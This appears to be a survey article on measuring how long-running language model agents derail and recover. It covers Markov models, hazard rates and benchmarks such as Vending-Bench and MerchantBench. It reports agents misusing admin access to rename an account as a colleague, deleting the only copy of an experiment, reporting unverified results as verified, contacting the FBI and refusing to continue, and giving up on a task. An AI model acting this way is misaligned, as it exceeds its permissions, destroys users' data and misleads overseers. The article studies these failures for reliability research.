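# Measuring spontaneous recovery from derailment in long-running language model agents

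## What do derailment and recovery mean?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a goal and a record of what has happened so far, chooses an action such as a web search, a mouse click or a shell command, reads the result, and chooses again. Agents now do work that takes hundreds or thousands of these steps, and they make mistakes along the way. In some runs the agent gets back on course without help, and in others it spends its remaining steps building on the mistake. The difference is hard to measure because people can disagree about which runs "recovered". The word covers several events, and often some of them happen without the others.

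### The loop and its record

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with its *harness*, the software around the model. The model only turns text and images into text. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, and may also retry failed calls, condense old history or restart the run.

The *trajectory* is the ordered record of one run: the agent's reasoning, its actions, and what it observed after each. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, describe the next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

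*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *g*, *τ*ₜ)

Here *g* is the goal, *τ*ₜ is the trajectory up to step *t*, and π is the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to choose each action in a given situation. A mistake can affect later steps because the agent chooses each action based on the whole trajectory, including the parts that are wrong.

In practice the model receives less text than the formula suggests. Every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a harness may set a tighter limit. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages, and in most experiments the harness passed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of history. The model could see older material only if the agent had saved it to a notepad or database and later looked it up. This kind of limit can remove corrections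 from the context as easily as mistakes.

### Errors, failures and what lies between

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers developed terms for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is the cause of an error, an *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is the moment the service departs from what it should be. Many errors never become failures, because the system may never need the corrupted part of its state or may overwrite it first. An undetected error is *latent*.

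An error is any wrong state, such as a bad file, a message in the wrong inbox, or a false belief, where a "belief" is a claim that the agent's later actions depend on. Task failure means that the run ends without the result the user wanted. *Derailment* lies between the two and is a stretch of a run in which an uncorrected error keeps the agent from making valid progress. Progress is valid if it is real given the actual state of things, whatever the agent believes. An agent can make an error without derailing, for example by leaving a typo in a file nobody will open.

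A *meltdown* is a derailment in which the agent's behaviour itself stops making sense. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes it as a shift from coherent, if incorrect, progress to loops, self-contradiction or invented tool results. One of Backlund and Petersson's runs, with the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, derailed before it melted down. The agent wrongly believed that its stock had arrived and gave orders to fill the machine, which was sensible given that belief. Later, in the meltdown, it wrote to a non-existent executive team, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about a $2 daily fee.

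Other authors use "derailment" more narrowly. MAST, a list of failure modes for systems of several cooperating agents, includes "task derailment", which *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as drifting from the objective to irrelevant topics. An agent that stays on topic but repeats a useless step two hundred times has derailed in the broader sense, though in MAST it would fall under a different heading, "step repetition".

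### Two runs

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 agent runs in which they marked errors and recoveries. In one run, the agent searches for a flight on the airline Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. The error begins at step 3 with the wrong selection, before the agent types anything. *Recognition*, the first step at which the agent shows that it has noticed the error, is step 5. The agent returns to valid progress at step 8, when it reopens Delta's site to resume the query.

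The other run, which went worse, comes from *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark by Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) that simulates a software company. Wang and colleagues retell it from the released log. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended 22 minutes later, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

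In the older vocabulary, the fault was the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the staff directory. It left two errors behind, a wrong name in a shared system and a belief that Alex had received the question. The second did most of the harm, because waiting is a reasonable thing to do for someone who has asked a question. Wang and colleagues note that two observations in the log displayed evidence of what had gone wrong, and that the agent acted on neither. (Xu and colleagues, in a brief mention of what appears to be the same incident, have the agent renaming another user. The log-based account is the more detailed one.)

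This run ended after 81 turns, so it is unknown whether the agent would have recovered with more. A run is *censored*, a term from survival statistics, when it stops before anyone can see whether a derailment would have resolved. Censoring affects the simplest measure in the field, the *recovery share*, which is the fraction of errors or derailments that end in recovery. Counting this run as a non-recovery assumes that the agent would not have recovered if the run had continued.

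### Three events that share a name

Suppose the waiting agent had stopped at turn 40, found the real Alex Turner in the directory and asked again. Its behaviour would make sense again, but the administrator account would still have the wrong name and the server would still not be running. Whether the run counts as recovered depends on whether recovery requires only coherent behaviour, or also repaired damage or a completed task. There is evidence that behaviour can become coherent without the damage being repaired, and that damage can be repaired without the task being completed.

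Coherence without repair appears in Wang and colleagues' own data. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of these, some response followed the error, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of the responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically the agent made a new plan and did something different next, but it still held the false belief behind the loop and soon started looping again in a slightly different way. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it leaves out most of the cases where a response worked. It shows that the pattern exists, but it can't be used to estimate how common the pattern is among all runs.

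*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict test of whether an agent that operates a computer has repaired damage. A recovered state matches its target if identical later actions lead to identical outcomes. The flight search passes if typing "SEA" into the departure field now has the same result as it would have had if the agent had selected that field at step 3. The imagined turn-40 agent fails because any message it sends from the renamed account goes out under Alex Turner's name. Duan and colleagues apply a looser standard, which also accepts a valid alternative route as long as the obstruction to the task is gone. By that standard, the turn-40 agent has recovered from its misdirected question, regardless of what it left in the user directory. The results of the two standards will differ most for agents that work around their own damage.

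Agents often repair their errors and still fail the task. Among the ReInBench runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in only 60.0% of those where they had resolved every marked error. An agent can correct every error and still run out of steps or lack a skill the task requires. More surprisingly, agents also completed the task in 20.6% of the runs where they had resolved none of the marked errors. This fits the observation by Avižienis and colleagues that a system may never need the part of its state that is wrong. The three events are therefore not stages that a run must pass through in order, and a completed task is weak evidence that the agent repaired anything.

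*Spontaneous recovery* means a return to valid progress through the agent's own continued reasoning and actions, without new outside help. A coherent plan based on the old false belief doesn't count, because it makes no valid progress. An agent can recover without completing the task. Leftover damage needs to be recorded separately, since a renamed account can affect the company long after the task is over.

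### What "spontaneous" rules out

Recovery is *spontaneous* when it happens without help that someone or something adds because the run has gone wrong, such as a hint from a person or a monitoring program, a reset, or a rollback to an earlier saved state. A return that follows such help is *assisted recovery*. An agent that sees the wrong page load and turns back has recovered spontaneously, even though it used feedback from its environment. An intervention may turn a run that would have failed into a success, which is a *rescue*, or a run that would have succeeded into a failure, which is a *harm*.

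Whether help comes from outside depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance, which requires an external agent such as a repairman, from fault tolerance, which does not. They add that repair becomes a form of fault tolerance once the system includes the people who do the repairs. Similarly, a retry by the harness is outside help if the system is only the language model, but if the system is the whole company, even a reset by the night shift counts as recovery without outside help.

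When the practical question is whether to leave a struggling agent alone, it is useful to count the model and the routine workings of its harness as the agent. A component that watches for derailment and then redirects or restarts the agent counts as outside intervention, even if it ships in the same software, because the question is whether such intervention is worthwhile. This boundary is a convention, and a study that draws it elsewhere can still be sound if readers know where it is.

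The convention also covers *takeover tests*, in which the experimenter starts an agent from a state and history that already contain an error. If the agent then returns to valid progress without help, the recovery still counts as spontaneous, even though the agent may not have made the error.

### The unclear cases

A tool's error message is the easiest case to classify. A file system returns "no such file" to any program that requests the same missing path, so recovery after that message is spontaneous. Recovery would be assisted if an experimenter rewrote the message to include the correct path.

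A customer's complaint that a parcel never came is part of the agent's environment, though it is harder to classify than other observations because it comes from a person and may contain a lot of information. Suppose the colleague who received the misaddressed question had replied, "I'm not Alex." If the agent then went looking for Alex, its recovery would be spontaneous, because an ordinary observation prompted it. The same reply would count as assistance if it came from an operator who was watching the run and wanted to correct the agent. When a complaint spells out the full remedy, it is worth recording the complaint alongside the recovery, so that readers don't credit the agent with working out what the customer told it.

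Automatic context summarising counts as routine when the harness does it whenever the context window fills, whether or not the agent has derailed. A routine summary can accidentally break a loop by deleting the repeated text that kept it going. This recovery is spontaneous for the agent as a whole, but it is poor evidence about the model inside it. If a monitor triggers the summary because it has detected a loop, the summary works as a reset and the recovery is assisted.

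Duan and colleagues count an agent's built-in retry and reflection mechanisms as part of self-recovery, which is consistent with the distinction above. But if the harness resends a request that timed out and the call goes through, the agent has not derailed, so there is no recovery to count. A borderline case is the Vending-Bench harness, which automatically reminds the model to keep going whenever it replies without using a tool. The reminder contains no diagnosis, so a recovery after it is still spontaneous, but it gives a derailed run more chances to recover than it would have if the harness ended the run there.

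Harness activity can also be mistaken for the agent's. In a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 25 in which a model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Treating a final answer as evidence that the run had resumed work would have miscounted all 25.

In the last case, an agent gets out of a loop without ever acknowledging it. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet keeps switching between the two product pages and learns nothing new. Eventually it selects the qualifying product without mentioning the wasted steps. They count this as recovery without recognition, which made up 172 of the 725 recoveries they recorded. An agent can also recognize a problem and fail to recover. In one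 of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

The model draws each action at random from a distribution, so a silent exit from a loop may be luck, with a different action bound to come up sooner or later. This may well be true of some of the 172. Whether an exit was lucky matters for judging what the agent understood, but the run returned to valid progress either way. The *per-step recovery probability*, written *r*, is the chance that a derailed run recovers at its next step, whether by luck or by reasoning.

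## Why measure recovery as well as failure?

A well-known calculation suggests that agents will usually fail at long tasks. If a task has *N* necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability *p*ᴺ. At *p* = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps and is 0.37 at 100 steps. Yann LeCun made the same argument in 2023 about text written by language models (recounted in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, 2025). He argued that if each token has error probability *e*, a text of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

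The arithmetic is right, but *p*ᴺ is the probability that a run contains no errors. It equals the probability of success only if agents never repair an error and every error makes the run fail.

The calculation also treats steps as independent, although an agent that has just made an error is more likely to make another. Khanal and colleagues found that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and they attribute this to positive correlation between errors. That explanation is doubtful, because correlation alone would push success above *p*ᴺ. If the average error rate stays the same, errors that cluster in some runs leave more of the other runs error-free. A faster fall means that errors become more frequent or more damaging as tasks get longer.

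### A model in which agents can repair errors

Wang and colleagues use a small model that allows for repair. At each step a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. "Contaminated" corresponds to "derailed", and the probabilities of moving from one state to another are:

| From | To clean | To derailed | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
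| Derailed | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*q* is the chance that a clean run derails at its next step, *r* is the chance that a derailed run recovers at its next step, and *b* is the chance that a derailed run fails for good. This model is an *absorbing Markov chain*. "Absorbing" means that there is a state no run can leave, which here is failure. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the run's current state, not on how it got there or how long it has been there.

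At each step, a derailment ends with probability *r* + *b*, so it lasts 1/(*r* + *b*) steps on average. It ends in recovery with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*).

The failure rate follows from one full cycle of clean work and derailment. The clean part lasts 1/*q* steps on average, the derailment lasts 1/(*r* + *b*), and the cycle ends in failure with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*). Dividing the chance of failure in a cycle by the average length of a cycle gives

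failure per step ≈ [*b*/(*r* + *b*)] ÷ [1/*q* + 1/(*r* + *b*)] = *qb*/(*q* + *r* + *b*)

The reciprocal, (*q* + *r* + *b*)/(*qb*), is exactly the average number of steps to failure for a run that starts clean. The formula approximates the failure rate of long runs well when failure is rare compared with movement between the other two states, but poorly when there is no recovery. With *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0, it gives 0.019, but the true rate in long runs approaches 0.03.

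Wang and colleagues use these values of *q* and *b* as an illustration. With *r* = 0, the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps is 0.11. Raising *r* to 0.25 increases that chance to 0.64, made up of a 0.58 chance that the run is clean at step 100 and a 0.06 chance that it is still derailed. No one measured these parameters from an agent, and a run that has not failed may not have finished its task.

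### Two agents with the same survival rate

In a hypothetical comparison, a careful agent rarely derails but recovers slowly, while a resilient agent derails three times as easily but recovers quickly.

| | Careful agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|
| *q* (derails) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| *r* (recovers) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| *b* (fails for good) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of no error in 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.05 |
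| Chance of surviving 100 steps | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Average steps before failure | 220 | 220 |
| Average length of a derailment, in steps | 10 | 3.3 |
| Share of derailments that end in recovery | 50% | 83% |

The two agents survive about equally often, although the *p*ᴺ calculation makes the careful agent look more than seven times as reliable. Each averages 200 clean steps and 20 derailed steps before it fails. The careful agent has a few long derailments and the resilient agent has many short ones, but the risk per derailed step is the same.

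No plausible number of test runs would separate 0.65 from 0.64, but an operator would want to treat the two agents differently. Restarting the resilient agent every time it derails would interrupt five recoveries for every failure prevented, while doing the same with the careful agent would interrupt only one. To tell the agents apart, the operator has to look at what happens after an error.

### What a half-life can show

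Perhaps we would learn more from success rates on tasks of many lengths than from a single success rate. The best-known data of this kind come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), by the research organisation METR. Agents attempted 170 tasks whose human completion times had been measured or estimated. An agent's *50% time horizon* is how long humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time.

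Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple model with a constant *hazard* fits these data fairly well. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the run has not failed yet. If it is the same for every minute a human would need for the task, the agent's 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the task length then squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks will succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

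Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that current agents recover poorly from their mistakes. The three-state model shows why the second inference is weak. In that model, the hazard starts at zero, rises and then settles at a constant level, whatever the value of *r*. The resilient agent recovers from five derailments in six, yet its hazard is almost constant after about ten steps and its half-life is about 150 steps. The careful agent's hazard takes about 30 steps to settle, and its half-life is nearly the same as the resilient agent's. A constant hazard is therefore consistent with every error being fatal at once, but also, after a short delay, with agents recovering often and at a steady rate.

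The constant-hazard model also fit the data imperfectly. Under a constant hazard, the 80% success horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve. In this curve, the probability of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* < 1, and rises if *k* > 1. The estimates of *k* for agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. If the hazard really falls within a task, one possible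 reason is that agents that get through the early difficulties are good at dealing with later ones.

The hazard could also appear to fall because some tasks are harder than others, as Ord had already noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 1% per minute and the other half a constant 10%. For very short tasks, the average hazard is 5.5%. By the 30-minute mark, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones and the apparent hazard is down to 1.6%. The curve falls as Ord described even though the agent's behaviour doesn't change during a task.

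Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects every curve of the kind METR fits. In the model, where tasks differ in difficulty by a random factor, a fitted curve sets only a lower limit on *k* within a task. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most models in the METR data, the curve is compatible with a constant or rising hazard. If the ratio is below a quarter, a falling hazard is also possible.

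Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task that is twice as long and equally hard per minute. If the hazard rises during a task, two short successes are more likely than one long one, because failure is more likely in the second half of a long run than in a fresh short run. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model, but found signs of a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the first data release, including o3 and GPT-5.

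That result is fragile. In the second release, none of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The inference also depends on a one-hour task behaving like the first hour of a longer task. The data would look the same if long tasks were simply harder than their human times suggest. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths and injecting errors, which would help separate these possibilities. Even if we knew the hazard, we could not work out *r* from it alone, because it combines *q*, *r* and *b*.

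### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

Separating *q* from *r* requires data from inside the runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) sets out a procedure for turning trajectories into an absorbing Markov chain. It groups steps into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, then counts how often runs move from each state to each other state, to success or to failure. If the matrix *Q* holds the probabilities of moving between working states and the vector *R* holds each state's chance of immediate success, then the chance of eventual success from each starting state is

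(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ *R*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each entry of (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ is the average number of visits to one state by a run that started in another. The 200 clean and 20 derailed steps of the two imaginary agents come from the same formula.

Unlike a success rate, a fitted Markov chain can predict how many runs would succeed with a larger step budget, and roughly how much a local change would help, such as a fallback tool that sends failed calls back to planning. Tran-Truong and Le also test whether the Markov assumption is acceptable. One test compares predicted and observed times to success, and the other checks whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. On 15 simulated collections of runs where the previous state did help, only the second test detected the problem, and it did so every time.

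The procedure works well on simulated runs, where its predicted success curves were within 0.053 of the observed ones. But Tran-Truong and Le generated those runs from Markov chains, and they say this result does not show that agents behave like Markov chains.

The choice of states can also change what *r* means. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, most of which had every step labelled correct or incorrect. After an incorrect step, the next step was correct 59.6% of the time in software engineering and 41.9% of the time in computer use. A two-state chain fitted to those labels would put *r* near one half, suggesting that most errors end within a step or two. But agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. A step can be labelled correct even if it relies on an earlier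 mistake, and such steps are not valid progress.

A scoring rule can even make recovery impossible to detect. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly released models on chains of tool calls in which each output became the next input, then fitted a statistical model with separate recovery rates for two kinds of error. A call counted as correct only if it matched the one that an error-free run would have made. After a wrong call, the agent had a wrong number and could not work out the right one, which depended on constants hidden inside the tools. None of the 580 wrong steps was followed by a correct one, and under this rule a model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same data as one that never did. The fitting software still returned precise-looking estimates and reported no problems.

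As a remedy, Noorain and colleagues propose crediting a call if it correctly continues from the number the agent actually holds. This makes scores somewhat less comparable, because each call no longer has a single right answer, and a high score no longer means the agent completed the task.

### When recovery depends on the length of a derailment

The three-state model gives a derailed run the same chance of recovery at its first derailed step as at its hundredth. Real agents don't seem to work this way. Duan and colleagues found that the median recovery took two steps for every model they compared, but some recoveries took far longer, particularly on web tasks.

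*SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks built by combining skills, records how often agents fixed a failed goal within their next few attempts to have it verified. At the 64K workload size, agents fixed 84.4% of failed goals within three attempts and 87.9% within seven. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the seven-attempt figure would be about 99%. At the 1M size, agents fixed 69.6% within three attempts and 73.0% within seven, but the latter would be 94% if the chance were constant.

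The difference is even larger once an agent is stuck. At the 64K size, a goal that was still broken after three attempts had roughly a one in five chance of being fixed in the next four. If the chance of a fix were the same on every attempt, that figure would be more than nine in ten. Censoring may explain some of the gap, if runs ended before the agent had made all seven attempts.

There are two possible explanations for the rest. Recovery may get harder as a derailment goes on, for example because the agent keeps rereading its own mistaken reasoning. Or each derailment may have its own constant *r*, so that those with a high *r* resolve quickly and those with *r* near zero remain. The half-life debate has the same ambiguity about tasks. The outlook for waiting a little longer is worse in either case, but the distinction matters a great deal when deciding what to fix, because clearing the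 agent's context might help with the first problem and do nothing for the second.

Assuming that *r* stays constant during a derailment can lead to overestimating the time before failure. Suppose the resilient agent has *r* = 0.25 for the first five steps of a derailment and no chance of recovery after that. Someone who observed only those five steps would estimate *r* correctly for them but predict an average of 220 steps before failure, when the true average would be 129. One solution is to divide the derailed state into "recently derailed" and "stuck", each with its own *r*, although estimating the second value requires enough long derailments.

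### The case for preventing errors

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on *r*, but comparing the two imaginary agents suggests otherwise. An agent with *q* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.05 survives 100 steps with probability 0.31. Cutting its error rate to a third turns it into the careful agent, and making it recover five times as fast turns it into the resilient one. Both changes improve survival by nearly the same amount, though the first is a threefold improvement and the second a fivefold one. In the formula *qb*/(*q* + *r* + *b*), halving *q* always lowers the failure rate by more than doubling *r* does. Which improvement is more worthwhile depends on how hard each is to achieve, which the model does not include.

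Prevention has a stronger advantage where mistakes are hard to undo. If *b* rises from 0.05 to 0.2 for both agents, the careful one survives 100 steps with probability 0.47 and the resilient one with probability 0.28. If *b* falls to 0.01, the resilient agent is slightly ahead, at 0.90 versus 0.88. Two agents tested where mistakes are easy to undo could therefore rank in the opposite order where mistakes are harder to undo.

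The model also overstates the benefit of recovery, because it assumes there is always some time between an error and irreversible failure, while some actions cause irreversible failure immediately. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) studies reinforcement learning agents that must learn without anyone resetting their environment, and it treats survival as a product of the chances of avoiding an irreversible state at each step. The same calculation applies to any agent that can do permanent damage in one action. If a clean run has a 0.5% chance per step of doing such damage, at most 61% of runs avoid it for 100 steps, however well the agent recovers from other errors.

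In an audit of language model agent runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible and none was necessary for the task. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and made room by deleting a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A measure of recovery based on the final result would count this as a good outcome.

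Attempts at recovery can also do harm. An agent that gets no reply after sending a payment may send it again, even though the first one went through. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks of this problem. In UndoBench, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Preventive measures can make recovery safer. In LIMBO, attaching a unique key to every request, so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

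*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a manual classification of successful runs from differently trained agents on 36 tasks. In some runs the agent anticipated the relevant pitfall, and in others it hit the error and then repaired it. Anticipation was more common at every training setting. Repair accounted for 39% of successes at the shortest training horizon and 44% at the longest. These counts don't show which ability took fewer resources to train, but a test that rewarded only repair would have given no credit for more than half of the successes.

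## What happens to agents in very long runs?

Much of the pessimism about recovery comes from a February 2025 study by Backlund and Petersson, of the company Andon Labs, in which models ran a simulated vending machine. They reported that every model they tested had runs that derailed, some of them into "meltdown" loops "from which they rarely recover". Their transcripts show in detail what such a derailment looks like, but are much less useful for finding out how often agents recover.

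The Vending-Bench benchmark gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula decides what customers buy. Each step is easy because the aim was to test whether an agent could keep doing simple things for a long time.

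Backlund and Petersson ran nine models, five times each, for up to 2,000 messages. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. They recorded net worth, units sold, tool use and the day on which sales stopped. One person played the same game for five hours as a comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 compared with the person's $844. But its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, its sales stopped 82% of the way through a run, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped after 13%. The person was still selling at the end.

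The paper doesn't count derailments or recoveries, so it can't give the share of derailments that agents recovered from. Its statement that agents "rarely" recover is the authors' impression from reading transcripts. Its closest measure is the day sales stopped, but one date per run can't show that an agent stopped selling for a month and then started again.

### One mistake, two outcomes

Most of the derailments began after a wholesaler's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to stock the machine, but the goods were not due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person could have solved this by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again in the afternoon.

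The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in which the agent reported a crime to the FBI started with this error. The agent also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the run. It searched for emergency contacts at message 190, announced the closure of the business at message 245 and wrote to the FBI at message 359. It took the daily fee for theft, although the fee was good evidence that the business was still open. From message 391, it responded to the harness's reminders by refusing to continue. It had not recovered when the run ended at message 1,076.

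A Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered from a similar state. At message 245, the agent declared that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was writing pleas for something to do and asking whether it was only a collection of algorithms. Around message 1,002, it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story who checked its inbox. At message 1,081, the character reread an email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods might have arrived after all. The agent had its helper stock the machine and made some sales.

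The agent received no new hint before this recovery. It reread old evidence after hundreds of identical reminders. If the run had been limited to 1,000 messages, it would have looked like a permanent failure.

The simulation also made recovery easier, because its clock moves only when the agent uses a tool. An agent that answers every reminder with a despairing message pays no fees in the meantime, whereas a real shop would have kept losing money. In the three-state model, the chance *b* of irreversible failure is close to zero while the agent uses no tools. Backlund and Petersson present this run as one of several that recovered, but they don't say how many did.

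Reminders did not help the agent in the worst o3-mini run. For about 1,300 messages, it kept writing that it was advancing to the next day but no longer called the tool that does this. The harness responded each time with a reminder to use its tools, but the reminders did not indicate that the previous attempt had not been a tool call.

The evidence counts against the simplest explanation for these breakdowns, that agents fail when their context windows fill up. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's window filled up with the average day on which its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

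This null result is weak, though, because with only nine pairs of averages, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The pair for Gemini 2.0 Pro seems to come from a single run, since the model's average and worst results are identical. The comparison also doesn't show how the contents of a full window affect an agent that has already derailed.

### Have derailments become rarer?

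Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the game to a simulated year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end.

Recent models do far better than those of early 2025. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs observes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse.

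The spread between runs supports the same conclusion. An earlier leaderboard lists each model's average over five runs with a margin, such as $15,515 ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the margin would be at least 25% of the average, even if it is a standard error, the narrowest of the usual choices. The margin is below 19% for every model in the top ten, so none of those 50 runs can have collapsed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did.

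Some runs could still have had smaller problems. If one run had earned half as much as each of the other four, the margin would be only 11% of the average on the same reading, and six of the ten models have a larger margin than that. A run by any of those six models could have gone badly wrong for several months and then recovered, and the leaderboard would look the same.

Agents still make errors in long runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models misremember prices all the time, yet the three models it covers each made more than $9,000. Agents may correct these errors, or the errors may not matter much, but nobody seems to have counted how often either is true. Further down the table, Grok 4.3's balance averaged $35, less than a tenth of what it started with, which doesn't show whether it derailed or just paid too much for its stock.

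Total collapse has become rarer among the best models, at least in this game. Part of the improvement comes from the game's new version, which has clearer scoring and better tools for notes and reminders. We don't know whether derailments have also become shorter, because the published results don't include their durations.

Other simulations are less encouraging. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a startup for 500 simulated days, and most leading models struggled to finish without going bankrupt, even in their best runs. But an agent can go bankrupt without derailing, because the simulated market is noisy and partly hidden, and an agent that reasons coherently from what it sees can still lose all its money.

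### Agents that gradually stop acting

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that gradually do less and less, which is harder to notice than a meltdown. Each agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 real products listed on a Chinese wholesale site. The shop holds no stock, so it buys each item from a supplier as soon as a customer orders it. Returns or bad reviews may follow much later.

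Twice a day, the agent gets a *decision window* in which it can use any of 26 tools. Time then moves on whether or not the agent has acted, unlike in the first Vending-Bench.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, with three runs per combination, for a total of 48 runs. The harnesses were ReAct, a minimal loop, and Hermes, which adds planning, memory, code execution and reusable skills. For comparison, three people with no experience of online selling also ran the same shop, as did a simple program that checked the shop daily and replaced products that had problems, using a market report.

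The table shows some of the averages. The activity column covers the least active 30 days of the run and gives the share of decision windows in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools.

| | Final net assets (thousand RMB) | Activity in the worst 30 days | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66% | 4,831 |
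| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Kimi K2.6, ReAct | 25.0 | 11% | 1,228 |
| Simple program | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 11% | 815 |

The best combination reached 27.3% of the people's final assets, and six of the sixteen did worse than the simple program. Many agents also became less active as the year went on. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct acted in 68% of its windows in the first quarter and 23% in the last. Checking on suppliers made up a growing share of its actions, while it rarely looked for new products or changed a price.

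In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on Day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful things to do. It then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. This derailment rested on a false belief, but a loop detector would have trouble catching it because such detectors need repeated actions and this agent was mostly not acting. The Meltdown Onset Point, a measure by Khanal and colleagues meant to identify when behaviour breaks down, would also have trouble because the behaviour was not chaotic.

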